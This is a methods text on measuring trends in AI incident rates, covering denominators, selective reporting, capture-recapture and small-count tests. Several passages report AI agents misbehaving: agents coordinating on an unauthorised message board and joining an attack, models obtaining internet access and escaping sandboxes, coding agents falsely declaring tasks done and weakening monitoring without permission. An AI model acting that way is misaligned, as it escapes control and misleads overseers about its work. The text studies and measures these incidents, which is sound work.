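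The comparison between the two versions of GPT-5 is more reliable than the totals. The drop from 20% to 8% is a 60% reduction, close to OpenAI's estimate that its improvements had cut inadequate replies in real use by 65%. The earlier step, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is less certain. Clinicians who graded a sample of 630 found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but a drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. If the clinicians' figure were right and the whole improvement had come in October, the average failure rate for 2025 would be about 49%, and failures would have grown about 2.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

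The figures can be extended to other companies' chatbots, which had roughly a third of users in 2025. Even if none of these had improved on 60%, the overall share would still have fallen, to about 42%. Both of these changes affect the size of the result but not its direction. The direction would be in real doubt only if OpenAI's tests misrepresented how ChatGPT had changed, which outsiders cannot check.

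The exposure estimate has a separate weakness. OpenAI published the 0.15% once, in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years. The tripling of exposure therefore reflects only growth in the number of chatbot users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, exposure more than tripled.

OpenAI's 0.15% is also a share of weekly users, not conversations. OpenAI gave a separate figure, 0.05%, for the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the announcement, reported the 0.15% as a share of conversations and multiplied it by 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues make the same substitution but acknowledge that one user may have several such conversations.

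### Choosing a denominator

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to measure deployed AI systems, treats exposure as part of the question rather than a later correction. The best denominator is therefore the one that comes closest to counting opportunities for the failure. An agent can delete a company's database only in a session where it has permission to change the database, so those sessions are a better denominator than all users of the product.

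Such figures are rarely public, so analysts use proxies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that uses miles driven for autonomous vehicles and GitHub stars for deepfakes. Programmers use stars to bookmark shared code, and the model gives older stars less weight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, describes the flaws of several commercial measures. The table combines the report's points with some that follow from the nature of each measure.

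| Denominator | Where it fits | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Autonomous vehicles | An easy mile counts as much as a hard one |
| Users | Spread of a consumer product | Says nothing about how much each person uses it, and misses most business use |
| Sessions or runs | Chatbots and agents | An eight-hour session offers more chances to fail than a single question |
| Tokens, the fragments of text that models process | Total computing volume | Models that reason at length use far more for the same job, and Google's total includes AI in ordinary searches |
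| Revenue or spending | Business use | Free users pay nothing, subscriptions hide intensity, and prices per token fall |
| GitHub stars | Open-source tools | A star shows interest, not use |

A change in the denominator's error over time matters more than the size of the error. If tokens overstate use by the same factor every year, the error cancels when an analyst compares years. But if models switch to long chains of reasoning partway through the period, tokens rise faster than tasks, and the failure rate will seem to fall. Counting sessions can have the opposite effect, because each session contains more opportunities for failure as people hand agents longer jobs. The rate per session may then rise even if agents make no more mistakes per hour of work.

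Some analysts use the total number of incidents as the denominator. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies AIID's entries automatically, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Over the same period, incidents from systems that generate video, voices or images grew to about half of the total. One kind of incident can fall as a share of the total because another kind has grown. If capability failures went from 60 out of 100 incidents to 90 out of 300, their share would halve while their number rose by 50%.

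### Developers' own logs

Companies that run AI systems can measure use better, because their logs contain both the failures and the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's review is one of the few from 2026 to report both the number of failures and the number of runs. It covered 141,006 test runs. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, specifies that a model could have obtained internet access in these runs. Counting the six affected runs gives a rate of about 4.3 per 100,000 runs, while counting the three incidents gives about 2.1.

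Both numbers in this rate come from one search of one set of records, which is a strength. But the rate describes cybersecurity tests, where the developer instructs a model to attack something, so it can't be assumed to hold for everyday use. It also covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. If only some of the 141,006 runs offered a realistic way out, the rate among those runs was higher. Anthropic searched its own logs, and any run with a breach that the search missed is counted in the denominator but not the numerator. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures by AI laboratories in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

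Anthropic's figure also can't be compared directly with the one from the Hugging Face breach, where about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the message board (58%) joined the attack. Those 1,200 agents were already exchanging messages on an unauthorised channel, while Anthropic's denominator includes every run with possible internet access. Comparing the companies would require the total number of OpenAI's runs under similar conditions.

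*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports rates per session for ordinary work. Its researchers evaluated 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from their own internal use. They looked for severe cases of "overselling success", such as declaring an unfinished task done, and of "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. They found overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and monitor evasion in 1.9%. At a rate of 1.8%, a million sessions would include 18,000 with severe overselling.

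A rate like this becomes evidence of a trend when someone applies the same definitions and judging method to transcripts from another period. Companies could make such comparisons possible with little effort by publishing the number of sessions they monitored and how they chose those sessions, along with the cases they catch.

### An index for all frontier AI

Trout and colleagues attempted the broadest ratio, covering frontier AI as a whole, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the analysis, has a commercial interest in AI being insurable. Its index of incidents averages four series:

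- AIID entries that involve generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's figures for complaints, moderation actions and child-safety reports;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and child-safety reports;
- lawsuits.

The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens, and business spending on model access, and it counts the spending twice.

By 2025, incidents had grown to about 3.8 times their 2023 level and usage to about 19.3 times, or roughly 100% and 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell by just over 80%. To test this result, the company recalculated the ratio leaving out each data series in turn, then each pair. The ratio still fell clearly in 44 of the 45 versions.

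The test shows that no single series drives the result, but it does not guard against a bias that most of the series share. The ratio of recorded incidents to use equals the failure rate multiplied by the reporting probability, so it falls if either does. Business spending grew 25-fold in two years. For AIID's count to grow as fast, journalists and volunteers would have had to notice and submit 25 times as many incidents. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting is AIID's dominant bias, and it would make the technology appear to improve faster than it does.

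Other biases work in the opposite direction. Banned accounts and moderation actions increase when a company looks harder for misuse, and they include harm that the company prevented. The lawsuits add allegations, and some of these are copyright claims over training data, which do not become more likely with each message a user sends. Trout and colleagues concede that the index of incidents is a weak construct and that three yearly figures cannot establish a statistical trend. They also concede that several series have gaps in 2023 and that consumer products dominate the usage index, although their report is about agents in business.

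The combined index fell by an average of about 56% a year, but the only comparison within one company shows a much smaller decline. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's complaints, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number per message fell by about 12%. Better detection at OpenAI may have masked some improvement. Still, the index shows only that usage grew much faster than these recorded signs of trouble. It is weak evidence that any particular kind of failure became rarer per use. It also leaves out severity, and Trout and colleagues think the largest losses from a single incident are growing.

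### When no denominator is defensible

Deliberate misuse is the hardest to measure, because attackers do not declare their attempts and many failures go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches per attack. Reports by the telecoms company Verizon listed 117 breaches at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most cases Verizon did not know the size of the firm, and it did not record whether AI was involved. Measuring exposure would require the number of attacks, including those that failed unnoticed. The researchers could estimate only the number of large firms, at 1,500 to 2,500, which does not show how often those firms are attacked. They left the case unclassified.

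A convenient denominator may even produce a rate that measures something other than what was intended. American complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, while the number of adults online stayed at around 249 million, so complaints per adult online rose by about half. If victims remained equally likely to complain, that rate is a fair measure of the burden on the public, but it does not show whether a scam had become more likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempts at deepfake scams had grown faster than the number of victims, which would mean a smaller share of attempts succeeded. They judged this case unclassifiable too, partly because the FBI first reported separately on AI in 2025, when about 4,400 of the complaints mentioned it.

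An analyst who has no count of scam attempts can still work out the break-even point. Complaints grew about 1.5-fold, so success per attempt fell if attempts grew by more than that and rose if they grew by less. Readers can then judge which is more plausible. This again assumes that victims were as likely to complain in both years, which is worth checking because surveys of American consumer fraud suggest that only about 4.8% of victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that proportion rose to 7.2%, complaints would grow by half with no additional victims.

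## Account for selective and changing reporting

Most AI failures never reach a database. As with the fraud complaints, this underreporting distorts a comparison between years only when the share of failures recorded changes, because a constant share cancels out.

The share of failures that get reported can change even when nobody reports differently. Suppose journalists cover half of all serious failures and one in a hundred minor ones. In a year with 100 serious and 10,000 minor failures, they publish 150 stories. If serious failures double the next year and minor ones stay level, they publish 200. Coverage has risen by a third, but total failures have risen by only 1%. Counting serious and minor failures separately removes the problem.

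### Press coverage against compulsory reports

In most fields nobody knows how many incidents the press misses. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and the distance driven each year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used these reports to check what AIID can show.

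They used the 75 self-driving incidents that AIID listed for July 2014 to February 2025, which were based on 565 news reports. Their comparison with California's collision reports starts in January 2019. They count 85 shared months, although the dates they give cover only 74. In that period, AIID listed between zero and four incidents a month, and California recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

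The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Shifting AIID by two months to allow for slow coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and slope of the count. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.062. An algorithm for detecting abrupt shifts found five in the state's series and three in AIID's, and only two of the dates matched.

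These results overstate how badly the press chooses its stories. A sparse record correlates poorly with a full one even if journalists pick collisions at random. If collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and the press covered one in twelve at random, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The kappa is also limited, because AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months and the phase for such months never occurs in the state's series, so the two series could agree in at most 46% of months.

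The two sources also cover different kinds of events. AIID's 75 incidents come from several places and include some involving Teslas, which need a human supervisor, and one in which the navigation app Waze was implicated during a wildfire. California counts only collisions on its own roads.

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, is better evidence of selective coverage. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell to almost none, from six to eight a month. Yet AIID's count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a burst of media coverage, though it could easily be due to chance. Someone who relied on AIID would have missed one of the largest changes in the industry.

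They also divided AIID's incident count by the miles self-driving cars drove in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

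Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the incidents. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it. The incident count comes from news coverage, so the rate per mile would also fall if journalists lost interest in minor collisions. The count also includes incidents outside California, while the mileage covers only California. Dividing the number of collisions in the state's own reports by the mileage would avoid both problems.

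Finally, they read the AIID entries as informed people would, without the state's data. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points. They assumed that no company makes its cars more dangerous, so that miles driven determine the number of incidents. This may be reasonable when looking for changes in deployment, but it takes for granted that each mile did not become riskier. They also already knew the industry's history, so the exercise does not show that a panel could have spotted the changes as they happened.

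### The deepfake series and its claimed break

Deepfakes have no compulsory record, so Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used GitHub stars for eight popular deepfake tools as a measure of exposure, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. They used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to allow for publicity. They then fitted a statistical model to the monthly incident counts and looked for lasting shifts in what the model did not explain.

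They found a break in March 2022. From then on, the remainder averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run level for 43 months, without returning to it. They link the break to the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion.

The dates do not fit. Roop appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion in August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the supposed effect. The monthly counts also point to a later date:

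| Period | Incidents per month |
|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 |

The periods in the table come from a more sensitive setting of the same algorithm, which put the main jump in January 2023. At that setting, the remainder for October 2021 to December 2022 was no higher than for 2017 to mid-2020. When Abraham and colleagues reran the analysis to test the weighting of the stars, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. They correctly emphasise that every version shows a quiet period followed by a raised one. But a cause has to come before its effect, and a break date that moves by 16 months is too imprecise to identify the cause. Even the latest date, January 2023, is too early for Roop to have caused the jump.

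The adjustments have weaknesses. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121). Incidents also lead to searches. Fake images of Taylor Swift, for example, drew worldwide attention in January 2024, so subtracting the effect of searches may remove real harm as well as publicity. The model also includes a smooth curve over time, which absorbs part of the growth. The remainder shows departures from that curve, so a steady acceleration in harm could barely appear in it.

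Exposure matters most at the end of the series. The last eight months had the most incidents, yet the remainder was close to its long-run average because stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents. The three forecasting models they fitted to the counts projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. The series is evidence of a large rise in *recorded* deepfake incidents in 2023, but does not show how much of the rise came from an increase in harm per use.

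### What changes the chance of a report

Drug regulators have long had this problem, because much of their information about side effects comes from doctors and patients who choose to report them. A safety warning or a news story can prompt more people to report a side effect, which specialists call stimulated reporting. Even if all the extra reports are genuine, it is a mistake to treat the increase as a sign that the drug has become more dangerous.

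A famous AI failure can have the same effect. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, which researchers believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing further sites within hours. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the first group had used.

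A group of volunteers that he belongs to soon claimed to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, and the original researchers added ten sites to their report. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and many were not independently confirmed. The growing list is evidence that people were searching, not that agents were posting more that week. Searching for phrases used by the first group of agents will also mostly find agents that behave like them, so the pattern may look more uniform than it is.

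A famous event can also end up with several entries in AIM, because its four-day window splits up coverage, which Mengesha and colleagues note often continues for months or years. AIID, by contrast, sometimes puts closely related events under one title.

Claims about a trend can also lead to more reporting on it. In early 2026 an informal AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Editors who see such a headline may look harder for deepfake stories, and some of those stories will enter the databases.

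Attention also fades as a type of failure becomes familiar. The first court filing with citations invented by a chatbot was international news, but similar filings no longer are. Drug safety has a similar pattern called the Weber effect, in which reports about a new drug peak around its second year on the market and then decline, although later research has not found it for every drug. Similar fatigue with AI incidents would reduce reports of common failures but not of novel ones. A database could then show a shift from old problems to new ones even if the old problems were still growing.

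Changes in how a database collects reports can also distort trends. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) write in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* that AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents, but they don't show the evidence. If they are right, part of the rise in 2023 happened because collection recovered, which is another reason to distrust a deepfake trend that depends on those two years.

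AIID is sensitive to such changes because it relies heavily on a few contributors. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined its 962 incidents and 4,743 reports as of March 2025. They found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors, so one editor joining or leaving could change a year's total. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues warn that the largest block of records in the registry of agent incidents comes from a single research site. They also warn that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes look worse because they publish more.

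### Searching old records

Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly. Parekh (2026), relaying the report in *AI*, writes that the episodes include escapes from sandboxes and attempts to get around monitoring, and that many were not yet public. Some happened in real use, and others in exercises where staff tried to make a model misbehave.

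A search on this scale could overwhelm any existing count. If the total were 30,000 and AIID accepted one in a hundred, the search would add 300 entries, nearly as many as the database held for all of 2025. Most would have event dates in 2026, because companies have better logs for recent months and searched them in response to recent scandals.

An investigator can reduce the distortion from selective reporting by recording how each incident came to light. The investigator can then count incidents that staff or victims noticed at the time separately from those found in a later search. Only the first count is comparable with earlier years in which nobody searched. The second can show a trend only if the search was equally thorough for every period.

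Late discovery also creates a gap between the date an incident happened (the event date) and the date the public learned of it (the disclosure date). IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a Manifold Security ledger that, as of 30 October, listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The incidents happened between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

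Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it benefits if companies' disclosures look inadequate. The ledger also contains only incidents that have already been disclosed, so it misses most of those that take a year or more to emerge. The true median delay between incident and disclosure is therefore probably longer than 70 days. Because of this delay, a cluster of disclosures in one month may reflect events from several months, and the most recent weeks will seem to have few incidents because theirs have not yet been disclosed.

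Of the 59 incidents in the ledger, companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% and the exact model and version in 12%. An investigator who wanted to know whether newer models cause more of these incidents could therefore match only about seven of them to a precise version.

### New duties to report

Companies rarely publicise their AI incidents unless they have to. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of listed companies. The companies had themselves reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. The filings need to cover only what matters to investors, and the sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

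Several new laws require reports to governments:

| Law | In effect from | Main duty to report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Providers report serious incidents to the EU AI Office | No general right to see the reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | Providers report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, normally within 15 days | No general right to see the reports |
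| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new oversight office |

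These duties will produce better records, as California's rule on collisions did, but they will also disrupt existing trend data. An official series starts from zero when the duty begins, and the early years will probably show a rise as companies learn what they must report. Analysts also cannot simply add the series together, because the laws define incidents differently. SB 53, for instance, mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers to get around controls, so it may not cover many cases where an agent leaves its sandbox without harming anyone.

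A duty to report can also change what a report means. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies that disclosed a risk of cyberattack were more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after 2011, when SEC guidance led companies to mention the risk regardless of their exposure. If AI developers respond to a law by reporting every doubtful case to be safe, the number of reports will rise and the average reported case will be less serious.

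### Correcting for delay

Some distortions can be corrected if the investigator accepts certain assumptions. For recent incidents that have not yet surfaced, the correction is:

estimated count = incidents recorded so far ÷ share that normally surfaces within the time elapsed

Suppose half of all agent incidents become public within 70 days, and a ledger holds six from a week that ended 70 days ago. The estimate for that week is six times two, or 12. For last week, when perhaps 5% have surfaced, the multiplier would be 20, so one recorded incident would give an estimate of 20, and no recorded incidents would give an estimate of zero. Estimates for the latest period are therefore very unstable. Abraham and colleagues corrected the last four months of their deepfake series in this way and capped the multiplier at five.

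The method assumes that new incidents surface as quickly as old ones did. This was untrue of the deepfake data, where incidents before 2019 often took years to enter the record, but the median delay from 2021 was one day. Applying the old delays to new incidents would have created a large false rise. The same could happen in late 2026 if companies under pressure begin to disclose within days. The correction also doesn't account for incidents that will never become public.

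Counting incidents by the wrong date can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues counted self-driving incidents by event date over the full 128 months, the expected number rose by about 44% every 37 months. Counting by report date had shown a decline.

### Using a comparison series

When publicity has increased reporting in general, an investigator can adjust for it using a second data series that publicity affects equally but the suspected cause does not. If recorded agent incidents rise fivefold while reports of other software failures in the same outlets double, the adjusted rise is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5-fold. The 2026 study that found a fivefold rise in scheming incidents used comparison series for a similar purpose.

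Drug-safety analysts make a similar comparison when they check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others. A general increase in reporting leaves these shares unchanged. But stimulated reporting usually concerns one side effect of one drug, so it raises that side effect's share as well as its count. Similarly, a scandal about rogue agents makes people report rogue agents but may not increase reports of biased hiring software. A good comparison series therefore has to cover incidents close enough to the topic to attract the same attention. If they are too close, the suspected cause may affect them as well, and dividing by the series would remove part of the real trend.

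### Estimating what every source missed

Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count wild animals, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. If the first list has n₁ incidents, the second has n₂ and they share m, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two databases hold 150 incidents each and share 75. The second then contains half of the first one's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is 300. The databases together hold 225, so 75 would be missing from both.

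The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two databases that both rely on news break this assumption, so the calculation gives too low a total. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, the press covered 300, and each database recorded a random half of those 300 and none of the other 700. The calculation would give a total of 300, because it estimates only the number of incidents that could have reached the databases.

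Missed matches have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. If editors failed to recognise 25 of the 75 shared incidents as the same events, m would be 50 and the estimate 450. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged AIID, AIM and a third collection called AIAAIC into 9,001 incidents, they set their software to keep records separate whenever a match was uncertain. This made sense for their purpose, because a wrong merger would erase an incident, but the same rule would inflate a capture-recapture estimate. Official summaries create a worse problem, because if California publishes only anonymised totals, outsiders won't be able to match its incidents with AIID's at all.

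More lists help, especially lists from different kinds of source. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents at sea went unrecorded. It notes which systems reported each incident and how many people died, divides the incidents into groups, and estimates each group's total separately. All the systems operated throughout the study period, which is rarely true of sources on AI. Even with many lists, any estimate of the number of incidents missing from all of them depends on an assumption that the lists can't be used to test. For AI, news reports, insurance claims and developers' logs would be a promising combination, because an incident that never becomes news may still lead to a claim or appear in a log.

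The overlap between the two databases can help show whether coverage is changing, even when the estimated total isn't useful. In the example, the first database found 75 of the second one's 150 incidents, or 50%. If it had found only 30% a year earlier, its count probably grew partly because its coverage improved. This check needs only two databases whose rules stay the same. But a steady overlap would not rule out a change that affected both, such as newspapers everywhere taking more interest in AI.

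## Test for a rise when events are few

Even when the counting rules, the amount of use and the share of incidents recorded all hold steady, counts vary from year to year by chance. Analysts usually describe this variation with the Poisson distribution. If incidents average λ per period, the probability of exactly k in one period is:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

If incidents average four a year, about one year in nine will have seven or more, and about one in eleven will have one or none. The count can therefore jump from one to seven without any change in the underlying risk.

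*A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025), a paper on radiocarbon dating, sets out the model's assumptions. The rate of events may change over time, but given the rate, the number of events in one period does not affect the number in another, and one event does not make a second more or less likely soon afterwards. AI incidents can violate this last assumption, for example when one fault affects many customers or one fraudster copies another.

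Clustering of this kind makes the variance of the counts exceed their mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson series. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham and colleagues checked for this in the self-driving incidents in AIID, which averaged 0.62 a month with a variance of 0.75. No incidents occurred in 57% of months, compared with the 54% expected in a Poisson series with the same mean. The Poisson model fits reasonably well, though mild clustering could go undetected in a series this sparse.

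### After no events, and after one

Having no incidents does not show that the rate is zero. The probability of no events in n units of exposure is e^(−λn), where λ is the rate per unit. This probability falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). If an AI agent completes 10,000 test sessions without leaving its sandbox, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million sessions in ordinary use would produce about 300 escapes.

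Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, a research organisation. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

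Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for a change in their rate takes fewer miles, but a clean record can still be weak evidence. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, covers Waymo's first million miles without a human driver, in which nobody reported an injury. RAND gives the rate for human drivers as 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. If injuries occurred independently, a fleet with that same rate would have a 46% chance of going a million miles without one. The upper bound on Waymo's injury rate was 3 per million miles, about four times the human rate.

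A first incident rules out a rate of zero but leaves the rate very uncertain. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the rate before seeing the data. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice when the analyst wants to assume little. For a Poisson rate λ, it is proportional to 1/√λ, and after one event in one unit of exposure it gives a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 4.67. If the unit is a year, the true rate could be anywhere from about one event every nine years to nearly five a year.

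Outside knowledge can narrow this interval. Suppose engineers expected 0.2 events a year before the incident, and the analyst gives that expectation about as much weight as half an event. The interval becomes about 0.03 to 1.3 events a year. The upper limit is much lower only because of the engineers' estimate, so the analyst should report the result under both priors.

### Comparing two periods

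Suppose a database has two incidents of a certain kind in one year and six in the next. If the rate per use did not change, each of the eight incidents fell in the second year with probability:

q = E₂ / (E₁ + E₂)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the exposures in the two years. With equal exposure, q is one half. The probability that six or more of eight incidents fall in the second year is then (28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 37/256, or about 14%. This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a rise at least this large if nothing had changed.

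Use of most AI systems has grown quickly. If use tripled, q is three quarters, and six or more of the eight incidents would fall in the second year 68% of the time even if the rate per use stayed the same. The incidents are then no sign that each use became riskier, although the public may still have suffered three times as much harm.

| Incidents in year 1 | Incidents in year 2 | p-value if use was unchanged | p-value if use tripled |
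|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 14% | 68% |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5% | 37% |
| 0 | 5 | 3.1% | 24% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.3% | 46% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.1% | 58% |

The first and last rows both show a threefold rise, but if use had stayed the same, only the last would be convincing. The test is called "conditional" because it takes the total number of incidents as given, and "exact" because it does not rely on an approximation that fails with small numbers.

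A simpler test compares an observed count with an expected one. *ICBM community cancer registry analysis* (2025) used this test to study lymphoma among people who served with US nuclear missiles. The researchers worked out how long each person had spent in each five-year age group and applied national cancer rates to get an expected number of diagnoses. They then calculated the probability that a Poisson count with that average would be at least as high as the observed number.

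This works when the expected number comes from a large body of data, as national cancer rates do, but not when it is itself a small count. If an analyst treats the two incidents in the first year as the true yearly average, the probability of six or more in the second year is only 1.7%, compared with 14% in the exact test. The exact test gives a higher probability because it accounts for the possibility that the first year's count was also low by chance.

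The analyst should also give a range for the size of the change. If two incidents in one period are followed by six in the next, and use stays the same, the 95% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from about 0.5 to 30, so the rate could have halved or risen thirtyfold.

For the same reason, failing to find a rise is weak evidence that there was none. If the rate had doubled, a test on eight incidents at the one-sided 5% level would have only about a 20% chance of detecting it. This chance is called the test's power. With equal exposure, a doubled rate puts two thirds of incidents in the second period instead of half, and a test needs roughly 55 incidents across both periods to detect this with 80% power. For a fivefold rise, it needs only about 13. Few narrowly defined types of AI failure have 55 well-documented cases, so for most of them an analyst can detect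 only large changes.

### The incident that started the investigation

People usually ask about a trend because an incident has just happened, and that timing biases the answer. Suppose a failure has a one-in-ten chance of happening in any month. An investigator starts work when it first happens and estimates the monthly rate by dividing one incident by the number of months observed. Averaged over many such investigations, the estimate would be about 26%, when the true rate is 10%. Leaving the incident out does not help, because the estimate would then always be zero.

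Climate scientists have this problem when they study a flood or heatwave soon after it strikes. *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* (Miralles and Davison, 2023) treats the event that prompted the study as a stopping rule, because it determines when the data end. A standard analysis tends to make such events look too common if it includes that event and too rare if it leaves it out.

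Miralles and Davison build the stopping rule into the calculation. They assume that each earlier observation had to stay below the level that would have prompted a study, and that the last had to exceed it. In their simulations, this substantially reduced the error in estimating the level exceeded once in 200 years on average. But researchers often can't say what would have prompted a study until something has, so they suggest checking whether the result holds under several plausible stopping rules.

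For AI incidents, a simpler remedy is to use the trigger incident to frame the question and then test for a rise in other data, such as incidents from the following year or older records that nobody had examined. If the investigator can't wait, repeating the test without the trigger shows how much the result depends on it. In the example above, dropping one of the six incidents raises the p-value from 14% to 23%. Dropping the trigger does not fully correct the result, because its date still determined when counting stopped.

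Choosing which incidents to investigate can also bias a series of studies. World Weather Attribution, a group of climate scientists, explained on Carbon Brief, a climate news site, that it prioritizes events with a large impact or strong public interest. It does not consider whether climate change is likely to have played a part. AI investigators could similarly agree to study every incident above a certain level of harm, including those that look like ordinary mistakes.

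### Windows chosen afterwards and repeated tests

A bad few months look more unusual than they are when an investigator picks them out afterwards. If incidents average one a quarter, any particular quarter has only a 1.9% chance of four or more. But the chance that at least one of twelve quarters has four or more is about 21%, and it is higher still if the three months can begin on any date. The 1.9% figure is therefore too low for a quarter that was chosen because it was the worst of the twelve.

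The choice of time window can affect whether events appear to be rising, as figures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) show. The NRC tracks "precursors", which are events at nuclear plants that raised the risk of damage to the reactor core. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports that 16 precursors in 2022–2024 involved failures of emergency diesel generators, equal to the highest three-year total in the programme's history. Yet the trend over the ten years from 2015 was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

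The best protection is to choose the window before looking at the counts. An investigator who has already seen them can simulate many series of events with a constant rate and note how often *any* window of that length contains at least as many events as the one observed. The diesel failures may still deserve an engineer's attention, because deciding what to inspect requires less evidence than claiming that a rate has changed.

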